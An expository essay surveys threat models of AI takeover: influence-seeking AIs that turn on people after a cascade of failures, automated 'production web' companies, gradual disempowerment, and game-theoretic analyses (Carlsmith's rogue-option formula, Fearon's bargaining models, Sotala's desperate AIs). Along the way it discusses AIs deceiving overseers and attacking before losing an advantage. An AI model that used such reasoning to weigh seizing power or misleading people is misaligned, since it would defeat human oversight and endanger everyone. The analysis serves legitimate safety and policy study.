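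At first, these influence-seeking AIs would make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might cause a few automated systems to fail, and their failures would disrupt others. Once people could no longer recover from the failures, the AIs would have little reason to keep pleasing them and would try to secure influence in the aftermath. They would turn against people at about the same time without having agreed to, as an uncoordinated takeover requires.

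Humans might lose control without a disaster. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They try to respond, but the response depends on the same automated systems. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compares such systems to 100 billion employees whom people have delegated their work to. People could not undo the change, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that did not want them to.

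This account does not require AIs to trust one another or share a goal, so it avoids much of what makes an AI conspiracy hard to believe. But it does require many AIs to have ambitions that testing has missed. Without those ambitions, only the measurement problem is left, and that is less clearly a catastrophe. Christiano says the early stages of that problem would look much like corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably argue about whether the AIs' purposes were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

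### Competition between automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes failures that require no plot or hidden desire for influence. He begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that use it heavily make deals faster, so other companies have to copy them or fall behind.

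Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. With robots and advanced manufacturing, they become a "production web" that can run without any outside company. They replace their staff, giving them generous retirement packages, and stop using human-run banks, which are too slow. Regulators then lose the records they need to understand what the companies are doing. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so it is hard to bring a case against the companies under competition law based on consumer harm.

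Even the directors cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In another version, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and the strict ones have to follow or decline. Every version ends the same way. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one company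 or correcting one AI would not stop the production web, because competitors would take over its role.

One reader asked at what point a company that did serve its shareholders would have to use its resources against them, since it could automate just as fully, join the same network and produce just as efficiently. Competition explains why companies in the story automate, but not why all of them stop working for people. Critch explains this by supposing that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, so his story still depends on widespread misalignment. Only the damage to shared resources doesn't require it, because companies can serve their owners faithfully and still ruin the air and water that everyone uses, as companies already do when nobody regulates them.

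In a faster version, the companies are automated organisations that exist only as software and make their own deals. Three of them start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own against the other two. None has a decisive advantage over the others, and their agreement keeps the peace, but humans still die out.

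Critch also describes a "flash war", in which the balance of power is part of the cause. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the war that follows kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision does not prevent this if the system has misinformed them and their orders are to retaliate.

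### When institutions no longer need people

Critch's story is mainly about companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to states and culture, and claim that people could lose control even if every AI followed its instructions. They begin by asking why present institutions serve people as well as they do. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because no society has ever been without it.

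Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AIs do the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose to competitors that use AIs, and people will lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats its people too badly risks a revolt. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would have much less to fear from them. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they do not need their taxes.

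The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs also create ideas and pass them on, an ideology that harms people could keep spreading without human followers.

A healthy institution may not be able to correct an unhealthy one. Suppose that the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but people now depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes. The policy works only if the state continues to care about its citizens when it has less reason to. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.

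*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Gradual loss of control therefore falls outside Carlsmith's typology, which is about AIs that seek power. Even if no AI sought power, people could lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Making AIs obedient would not prevent this, because they would be obeying companies and governments that were themselves under pressure to do without people.

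### Would people resist?

All these accounts hold only if people let the change happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that disruptive technologies have usually met. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Film and television writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

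He also doubts that the loss of control would be global. The European Union has stricter AI laws and more worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. Countries would probably automate at different speeds, and some might stop or turn back.

This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift into powerlessness without a struggle, but it doesn't show that they would win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Christiano expects some states to "really put on the brakes" and then quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Resistance would have the best chance early on, while companies still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. Later, a violent conflict between supporters and opponents of AI might be the kind of shock that Christiano thinks could set off a wider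 collapse.

### Is relative decline a catastrophe?

Matthew Barnett objects that the word "disempowerment" covers two different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, humans live in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett considers the first acceptable and more or less the default, and the second much worse and less likely. He complains that a general argument that humans will be disempowered can seem to establish the second.

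Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or become richer but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can look very attractive in terms of income. If the world economy grew a thousandfold while the human share of income fell from 100% to 1%, people would be ten times as rich as they are now.

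That figure doesn't account for things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the price of land rises in line with the whole economy because AIs want it for data centres and solar panels. People with 1% of the world's income who had to rent or buy land could then afford at most about 1% of it, whereas farming now uses more than a third of the world's land. They might have ten times as many manufactured goods and still be unable to afford food, unless they found a way to grow it on far less land. People who already owned land would gain from the higher price. Whether relative decline stays comfortable therefore depends a great deal on whether people can keep what they own.

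Humans might keep their property even if they lost control. Pensioners live on savings that younger and stronger people could take from them, and small shareholders receive dividends from companies they cannot control. AIs with different owners or goals would need contracts and property law to deal with one another, so they might avoid robbing humans because doing so would weaken the law.

But the voters, judges and police officers who protect pensioners have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, while no AI expects to become human. AIs could also respect one another's property but not ours, just as European settlers enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the indigenous peoples of North America.

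History offers examples of both of Barnett's futures. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which had a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of these families stayed rich for generations, so they are an example of comfortable decline. Landlords in countries that became communist lost their land and often their lives. One of Barnett's readers fears the same would happen to humans, because they would consume a great deal and produce almost nothing. As the English aristocrats declined, the state still enforced their property rights and they still had seats in Parliament. Humans might have neither advantage if AIs ran the courts and the police.

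Legal ownership may also protect people less than it seems to. Christiano's investors own their shares throughout but lose any real say over how their money is used. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AIs wrote and interpreted the laws, the laws might become too complex for people to use without an AI's help. An owner who needed AIs to explain what she owns and defend it in court would depend on their goodwill as much as on her legal rights.

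The same reader asked how humans who made a peaceful bargain with AIs could know that the AIs would not take everything later, once they were even stronger. Humans could easily sign an agreement giving them 1% of all income, but they would struggle to enforce it. This is a serious problem for Barnett's forecast, even if the comfortable future is acceptable, as he believes. Kulveit and colleagues reject even that future, because humanity could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards its own ends. Humans would also be unable to stop that future from turning into the other one if those with power over them ever had a reason to cut their share.

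## Would an AI use an advantage if it had one?

An AI that could take over the world might still have no good reason to do it. The choice depends on its goals and its opponents. If it faces only humans it is certain to beat, even a slight preference for more power makes a takeover worthwhile. If other AIs would resist, it has to consider what it would lose by failing. But rivals can also lead an AI to attack sooner, because one of them might attack first.

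### Why an AI might show less restraint than a government

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human group might not use a decisive advantage and argues that each may be weaker for an AI.

People and governments usually value each extra amount of money or land less than the one before. A person won't normally stake all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and a state won't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of making it ten times as large. In both bets, the average result equals the stake. But if the value of territory to a state rises with the square root of its size, ten times the territory is worth only about 3.2 times as much to the state, and a 10% chance of getting it is worth about a third of what it already has. An AI that valued every extra factory as much as the first would be indifferent to the same bet, and would accept it if the chance rose to 11%.

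In Katja Grace's reading group, Larks suggested that the United States, when it alone had nuclear weapons, would probably have declined a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed. An AI might accept the gamble if it did not mind risk, followed no moral rules and wanted the resources of outer space.

People also follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the result, or stop looking for a better outcome once they find one that is good enough. They hesitate to use an advantage because revolutions often disappoint those who start them, but a superintelligence might foresee the consequences more clearly.

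A further problem for groups of people is that conspirators can turn on each other. Bostrom imagines sixty members of a group of a hundred taking power from the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules. A single AI with one set of goals does not have this problem. The argument therefore applies to an AI that can win alone, and much less to an alliance of AIs with different goals.

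Bostrom's last reason is cost, which would fall as the advantage grew. For example, a leader with extraordinary skill at propaganda might not need threats to persuade most people in other countries to lay down their arms.

This shows that an AI could lack human restraint, but not that it will. Developers may train AIs to be cautious or content with modest results, and AIs that learn from human writing may pick up human attitudes to risk.

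### Weighing a takeover against the alternative

In Carlsmith's more detailed account of the decision, an AI must first be able to make plans and carry them out, and must care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes has no time to take power. Carlsmith expects many future AIs to meet these conditions, because people will want AIs that can run a company or look after a pension for years.

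Such an AI can then compare its best plan for gaining power in ways its makers did not intend (its best rogue option) with its best non-rogue option. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, wants $10 million in those circumstances, dislikes lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

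The same considerations can be written as a formula, with *V* for the value of success, *I* for how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do, *F* for the cost of failure and *S* for the value of the best non-rogue option. If *p* is the chance of success, going rogue is the better choice when:

*p*(*V* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

The chance of success must therefore be higher than:

(*S* + *F*) ÷ (*V* − *I* + *F*)

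Now suppose the AI can take over very easily and in many different ways. It would almost never fail, so the consequences of failure hardly matter to its decision. It can also choose a method it does not object to. If its training has made it unwilling to lie, for example, it may find a way to mislead people that it does not classify as lying. Its decision then depends only on whether *V* is greater than *S*, that is, whether it prefers ruling the world to not ruling it.

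Almost any goal could produce that preference. Bostrom describes an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith, points out that the takeover would have to be extremely easy for this to make sense. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip, and a failed takeover would lead people to destroy it. Even with a 99% chance of success, the AI would be risking a 99.9% certainty for a 99% chance of something very slightly better.

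The opposition matters because it changes *p*. In the earlier illustration of strength, AI A had a 91% chance of beating unaided humans and a 59% chance if another AI, B, helped them. The table starts from the invented values in the earlier revolt example (10 for success, −20 for failure and 3 for ordinary work) and changes one at a time.

| AI's values | Chance of success needed | Attacks humans alone? | Attacks humans and B? |
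|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 77% | Yes | No |
| Ordinary work is worth 7 | 90% | Yes | No |
| Dislike of the methods costs 5 | 92% | No | No |
| Failure costs only 2 | 42% | Yes | Yes |
| Success is worth 100 | 19% | Yes | Yes |

In the first two rows, B's willingness to fight for humans prevents the attack. It makes no difference in the last two, where the AI has little to lose or a great deal to gain. A rival therefore deters some AIs but not others of equal strength.

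A war against B could also reduce the value of winning by destroying what the winner hoped to gain, which is more likely if B is strong. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who might gladly accept a peaceful and prosperous kingdom as a gift, but not want it if the only way to get it was to destroy it with nuclear weapons.

If takeover is possible in only a few ways, it may also be easier to make the AI unwilling to use them. An AI whose only route to power involved hacking data centres and lying to people might stay loyal if even fairly crude training had given it a strong enough dislike of both. This is less reassuring if the AI is much better than its trainers at finding other routes.

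One reader of Carlsmith's essay expected misaligned AIs to place almost no value on their non-rogue options, because their goals would have so little in common with ours. In the table's starting example, reducing the value of ordinary work from 3 to zero lowers the chance of success the AI needs to justify an attack from 77% to 67%, and the AI would still not attack humans and B. Placing no value on ordinary work is therefore not enough to make an attack likely unless the AI also has little to fear from failure.

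The same reader also worried that an AI in this position would choose plans that looked harmless while gradually improving its chances. This problem is more serious, because an AI that decides not to attack today may be preparing to attack later.

### Conquest or trade?

Matthew Barnett argues that an AI would usually do better by working within the law, even if it could take over the world. It could sell its services, invest the money and buy a huge number of paperclips. A war would use up resources and might end in defeat. Barnett accepts that humans might be easy to beat, but thinks this also reduces the benefit of beating them, since weak opponents pose little threat to an AI's power. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he stresses that a takeover can be possible and easy without being rational.

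Barnett does not assume that AIs would share human values. Many people think human values would lead genetically enhanced humans, or copies of human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary people instead of conquering them. Barnett replies that in standard economic models of war, parties stay at peace because of what they would lose by fighting, and that these models apply even to parties whose goals have nothing in common.

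In a simple version of these models, an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 100. The AI would win a war with a probability of 80%, and each side would lose 5 by fighting. War is therefore worth 75 to the AI and 15 to humanity, so both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 75 and 85.

If the AI would win 99% of the time and each side would lose only 0.5 from a war, such deals still exist, but they give the AI between 98.5 and 99.5 and humanity at most 1.5. Barnett's argument therefore gives us reason to expect peace, but not to expect that humans would do well out of it.

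The range of deals both sides would accept is exactly as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so it shrinks as those losses fall. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this kind of model to AIs with roughly human-level power and excludes much stronger ones. He notes that the model doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side's losses become negligible. Barnett's case is therefore strongest when an AI would have to fight other capable AIs, and weakest when it has a decisive advantage over everyone.

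An AI that is indifferent to risk and would lose everything if it failed would do better on average by attempting conquest if its chance of winning everything were greater than the share of the world's resources it could get peacefully. This rough rule ignores the resources that war would use up or destroy. Under it, an AI that could peacefully get 99% of the world's resources would need more than a 99% chance of victory, while one that could get only 5%, perhaps because it had many equally capable competitors, would need only a little over 5%.

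If each party's peaceful share and its chance of victory are both proportional to its strength, it can expect to get as much from war as from peace, before counting losses from fighting. Any such losses make peace the better choice. Conquest becomes attractive if a modest lead is enough to win nearly every time, or if the law gives AIs much less than they could take. An AI strong enough to seize half the world but with no right to own property would gain a lot from war.

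### How large is the waste?

Readers have given Barnett several reasons why an AI might accept the waste of a war. One is that an AI that expects to build vast structures in space may regard damage on Earth as trivial. If it spent 50 years rebuilding after a war and then used the resources it had won for a billion years, the delay would equal 0.000005% of that time.

This answers the objection about waste but strengthens the objection about risk. If the AI values every year equally, it should be willing to wait ten million years to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. A patient AI would therefore fight only when victory was almost certain, unless waiting made its prospects worse.

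Another of Barnett's readers pointed out that even weak humans could build a new AI with different goals. If each decade brought a 1% chance that people built one that took everything from the first AI, the risk over a century would be almost 10%. An AI that already had 99% of the world's resources might therefore attack humans to protect itself, even though they had hardly anything worth taking. It could also remove the danger without a war by controlling what people built.

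An AI might use its advantage without violence in several ways. In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one commenter imagined AIs inventing an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starved to feed a growing robot economy. In another example, AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with factories that boil the seas. Barnett considers the second case violent and unlawful. He limits his argument to takeovers of that kind and concedes that it does not cover a lawful, peaceful transfer of power. An AI with the extraordinary skill at propaganda that Bostrom describes could therefore avoid most of the drawbacks that Barnett's argument relies on.

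### Why rational parties still fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, takes the main puzzle about war to be that wars happen even though they are wasteful. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred, not only that each expected to gain by fighting.

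Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from war while others bear the losses. The second case could easily apply to an AI that does not care how many people die. He considers three explanations for war between rational parties that do bear the losses.

Private information can prevent an AI and humans from reaching a deal. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has a reason to mislead the other to get better terms. One of Barnett's readers imagined an AI that thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a war while humans think the odds are even. If each side would lose 5 of the 100 units at stake by fighting, the AI will not accept less than 94 and humans will not accept less than 45. Those demands total 139, so no division satisfies both.

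Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between AIs and humans because people struggle to measure AI abilities and understand AI systems, the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently, and nobody has experience of such a war. An AI could correct the humans' mistake by revealing how it planned to win, but that might let them block the plan.

Barnett accepts that human misjudgement could start a war with AIs, but he points out that people misjudge one another constantly and most of them live in peace. He doesn't see why replacing one irrational party with a rational one should make war more likely. His point about rationality is fair, but he leaves out a difference in evidence. Governments can compare armies and study past wars, while no one has a record of how an AI that is trying to win would perform against the world's defences.

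**Inability to commit.** Two sides may go to war even when they know of a deal both would prefer, because they can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one before it grows too strong. The rising power could promise future concessions to prevent the attack, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

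AI abilities could change much faster than the strength of states does. If an AI is gaining power, people have a reason to shut it down while they still can, because it cannot commit to being generous later. If the AI is ahead but expects to lose its lead to better control methods or a newer model, it has a reason to act soon.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next year. With the same costs as before, war now is worth 75 to it. Humans can offer it 75 today, but next year they would expect to get 75 by fighting, so they would have no reason to leave it more than 25. The AI knows this and will attack now unless humans can give it something they cannot take back later.

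This argument is a better answer to Barnett than the one about waste, because it applies even if war is wasteful. It is also why even a small or brief advantage over humans can make an AI dangerous. The argument works only if the AI notices that its advantage will disappear and cares about what happens after it loses power. An AI that cared only about its current task might not mind being replaced.

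Some disputes, such as a quarrel over which prince should have the throne of Spain, seem to allow no compromise because the stakes can't be divided. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation for war, because states can usually offer something else in exchange, take turns or draw lots. An AI and humanity could likewise divide money, land or outer space. Control over building new AIs might be harder to divide, since even one hostile superintelligence could be too many. The two sides could draw lots for it, but the winner would have to trust the loser to accept the result, which brings back the commitment problem.

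It may also be hard to keep a war limited once it has begun. Goldstein notes that human enemies sometimes restrain themselves by sparing each other's civilians or respecting a border. These limits work partly because both sides have civilians and territory to protect. AIs may have neither, so it is unclear what restraint they could offer in return.

### Acting before it is ready

An AI that would prefer to wait until victory was certain might have to act sooner. Sotala considers two AIs, each of which could gain a decisive advantage if it prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is poor.

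As an illustration, suppose that an AI would succeed with a probability of 30% if it acted now. Waiting would raise this to 90%, but there is a 70% chance that a rival would move first and end the AI's hopes. The overall chance of success from waiting is:

30% × 90% = 27%

The AI does slightly better by acting now, although its plan will probably fail. Waiting becomes the better choice if the chance that a rival moves first is below two-thirds. At 60%, for example, waiting would give the AI a 36% chance of success.

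This calculation assumes that the AI cares only about its chance of winning. The table below also includes the values used earlier, with success worth 10, failure −20 and ordinary work 3. It assumes that a rival has a 70% chance of moving first unless the AI acts now, and that a rival that moves first always wins.

| AI's choice | A rival's victory is as bad as failure (−20) | A rival's victory is neutral (0) |
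|---|---|---|
| Attack now | −11 | −11 |
| Wait, then attack | −11.9 | 2.1 |
| Never attack | −13.1 | 0.9 |

Fear of a rival gives an AI reason to attack prematurely only if it regards the rival's victory as a disaster, which makes attacking now the least bad choice. An AI that doesn't mind who wins should wait. Two AIs with similar goals would therefore have less reason to race, and two with opposed goals might still avoid a race if they could trust each other to keep an agreement.

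Rivals make an AI's attack less likely to succeed because they may resist it, but they also make waiting more dangerous because they may try to take power themselves. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the AI expects them to defend the existing order or overthrow it. Loyal AIs known to have no such plans would deter an attack without giving anyone a reason to attack early.

Sotala adds that an AI that acts early may want only enough independence to survive a takeover by a stronger AI, rather than control of the world. In his scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned AIs that are not yet very capable. Each suspects that another may be stronger, and rebels even though it knows it will probably fail, because it expects worse odds if it waits. People eventually contain them all, but some of the AIs do catastrophic damage first. None of them ever has a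 decisive advantage over humans or over the other AIs.

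## What if the holder is a state or a company?

When governments talk about winning an AI race, they mean one country gaining an advantage over others. Those rivals have their own armies, factories and AI systems, and several have nuclear weapons. A decisive advantage is harder for a country to gain than for an AI that has to beat only people without comparable machines, because the country's rivals may be just a few months behind it and could destroy its cities.

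### The argument for racing

People who want their country to race usually want it to be the first to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this view: that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that another country is already racing or probably will start.

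Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes all four assumptions in *Situational Awareness* and says that the survival of the free world is at stake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses him alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) argues that democracies should band together and gain "robust military superiority" through AI. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without an equal. A later essay by Amodei calls a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), and also warns that AI could escape human control.

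The idea has official support too. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel urged the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" over China. He thought that even nearly equal abilities would be hazardous, because the two countries would then lower their standards to compete (CNAS, 2025).

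Most supporters of racing say that they want to prevent an enemy from dominating them, not to dominate anyone. A country that cares only about its own survival might therefore race as hard as one that wants an empire. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show why with a simple game between two countries, in which the numbers stand for how good each result is:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
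|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 for us, 3 for them | 0 for us, 4 for them |
| **We race** | 4 for us, 0 for them | 2 for us, 2 for them |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

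Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a race is more dangerous than this, because it leaves developers less time for safety research and governments less time to negotiate or pass laws. They reduce the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1. Each country's best choice is still to race, because 1 is more than 0. To undermine the case for racing, one has to show that winning alone is worth less than 4, which would be true if the winner could not dominate its rivals or could not control what it had built.

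### What a decisive military advantage requires

Katzke and Futerman use the term "decisive military advantage" for what the winner of the race would get, and they name two conditions for it. They argue that anyone who wants to race has to assume that superintelligence would meet these conditions, but they do not claim that it would.

The gain in military power must come faster than rivals can match it. If AI improved armed forces gradually, other states would build their own systems and roughly keep up. They would also see the danger and could intervene before the leader had finished. This is why Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence and not AGI. A state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, as with earlier industrial technologies, which takes long enough for others to do the same.

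The new technology must also let its holder stop nearly every nuclear weapon a rival could launch in retaliation, because being stronger is not enough. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city in the process.

Destroying every warhead in a nuclear arsenal is hard. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, two warheads survive on average, and the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even if the chance for each warhead were 99.9%, at least one would survive 18% of the time. The chances might not be independent, though. An AI that broke into the command system could disable all 200 at once, while an attacker that failed to find one submarine would miss every missile on board. Missile defences could also stop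 some of the surviving warheads.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could weaken nuclear deterrence well before it reached this standard. Better intelligence could reveal where an opponent's missiles and submarines are, and fast autonomous weapons could attack its command posts. Leaders who relied on AI for advice might also have less time to think in a crisis. An opponent that merely suspects its weapons are vulnerable has a reason to keep them ready for immediate launch and to treat ambiguous signals as an attack. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would be tempted to launch one. AI that could find those weapons would make a first strike tempting again.

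The risk of nuclear war could therefore rise before any state had a decisive advantage, and even if no state ever got one. The American monopoly of the 1940s is a poor guide to this risk because no other country could then retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### A rival one step behind

Supporters of racing seem to imagine that AI will become good enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat a country at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could defeat one at level 29. Rivals' AI will also have improved by then, so a system that would give a decisive advantage over today's AI need not give one over theirs.

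How much this matters depends on how much each level adds. If each one makes a country 20% stronger, then in the earlier share-of-strength model, a country one level ahead would win 55% of the time and a country fifteen levels ahead 94% of the time. A country would need a thirteen-level lead to have ten times its rival's strength. But if a single level multiplied strength by ten, one level would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that nobody has shown that a level adds that much. They also accept that AI might improve its own algorithms quickly enough to produce large leads, and they call this an open question.

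They give several reasons why a rival would stay close, one of which is theft. In 2025 the security of AI companies was generally at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five protects a company against a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival that steals a new copy of the leader's AI every three months is never more than about three months behind, but that could still be an eightfold gap in ability if ability doubled every month.

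Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training their own models on its answers. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes Chinese developers who gain unauthorised access to American models to do this. The three-month lag of the best Chinese open-weight model in late 2026 is consistent with this practice.

A third reason is that wars are fought with weapons, which have to be built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical research on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that a lead in AI would turn into military dominance slowly. If robots remain hard to build, a country with excellent software may have no more drones than its neighbours. This argument is strong for the next few years but weaker after that, because a superintelligence might design much better factories.

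Several research institutes have reached similar conclusions. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* warns that winning the race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit, and that a country needs to explain how a better model would lead to victory. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies, not a sprint to a finish line. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes finds that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. Stokes considers how each country could lose power as well as gain it, whereas the race argument leaves out the possible losses.

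Dominance could also come more slowly. RAND researchers have proposed the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself and becomes permanent. A country could reach that position by growing faster than its rivals for long enough, without a sudden jump and without defeating anyone's missiles. Its rivals would have years to respond, but it might be hard to say when they should.

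### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to stop the rival's project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman consider how a racing country might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing either. It might try to keep the project secret, but a project that needs such enormous data centres is probably impossible to hide. Its rivals might hold back because they expect to win, but they will expect this only if the race is close, and then the country itself may lose.

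Katzke and Futerman don't think fear of American nuclear weapons would necessarily prevent an attack. Russia or China might judge that a limited strike, perhaps by hackers or with conventional missiles, would lead only to a limited war, and prefer that to permanent inferiority.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to use this danger as a deterrent. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival that made a bid for dominance. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, escalate to open cyberattacks, and end with bombing data centres. If every government knew that its rivals would respond this way, none would have much reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out these steps in advance and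 to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Sabotage is attractive partly because it can happen before a rival's project is finished. Cutting off a data centre's electricity is much easier than winning a war against the superintelligence that the data centre might one day produce. A country that could not resist its rival's future AI may therefore still be able to stop the rival from building it.

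The main objection is that the new doctrine differs from nuclear deterrence in the most important respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see. Under the new doctrine, a country would have to strike first, against an opponent that may have nuclear weapons, because of what it thinks an AI system will soon be able to do. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by three RAND researchers (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), examines the proposal. One of them, Michael Mazarr, sets out the difficulties in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He calls the idea compelling, but he doubts that the threat would be credible or that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable. No clear threshold separates an acceptable project from an unacceptable one, and the threats themselves could make relations between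 the great powers less stable.

Real bids for dominance would presumably be rare, which makes the problem with intelligence worse. Suppose that one in twenty of the large AI projects a country watches is such a bid, and that its spies recognise 90% of these bids but wrongly raise the alarm over 10% of the other projects. Only about a third of the alarms would then be genuine. A country that attacked after every alarm would mostly be attacking projects that posed no such threat, but if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

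Sabotage also works best when AI progresses fast enough to frighten governments but slowly enough for them to act. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on such a period, which may not occur. If AI improves suddenly, a rival may discover the danger only after the leader has won. If it improves gradually, no training run is an obvious target, and an attack would only delay progress, since the researchers would still know what they had learned.

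Covert sabotage can work. Stuxnet, a cyberattack widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it repaired the damage and continued enriching uranium.

Opponents of the doctrine disagree with its supporters about whether data centres should be easy to destroy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. They draw on the Cold War, when each side became calmer once its weapons could survive a first strike. Mazarr also prefers resilience, together with mutual restraint and reassurance. By contrast, in AI 2040's *Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and others, countries deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction"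 as part of an agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040.

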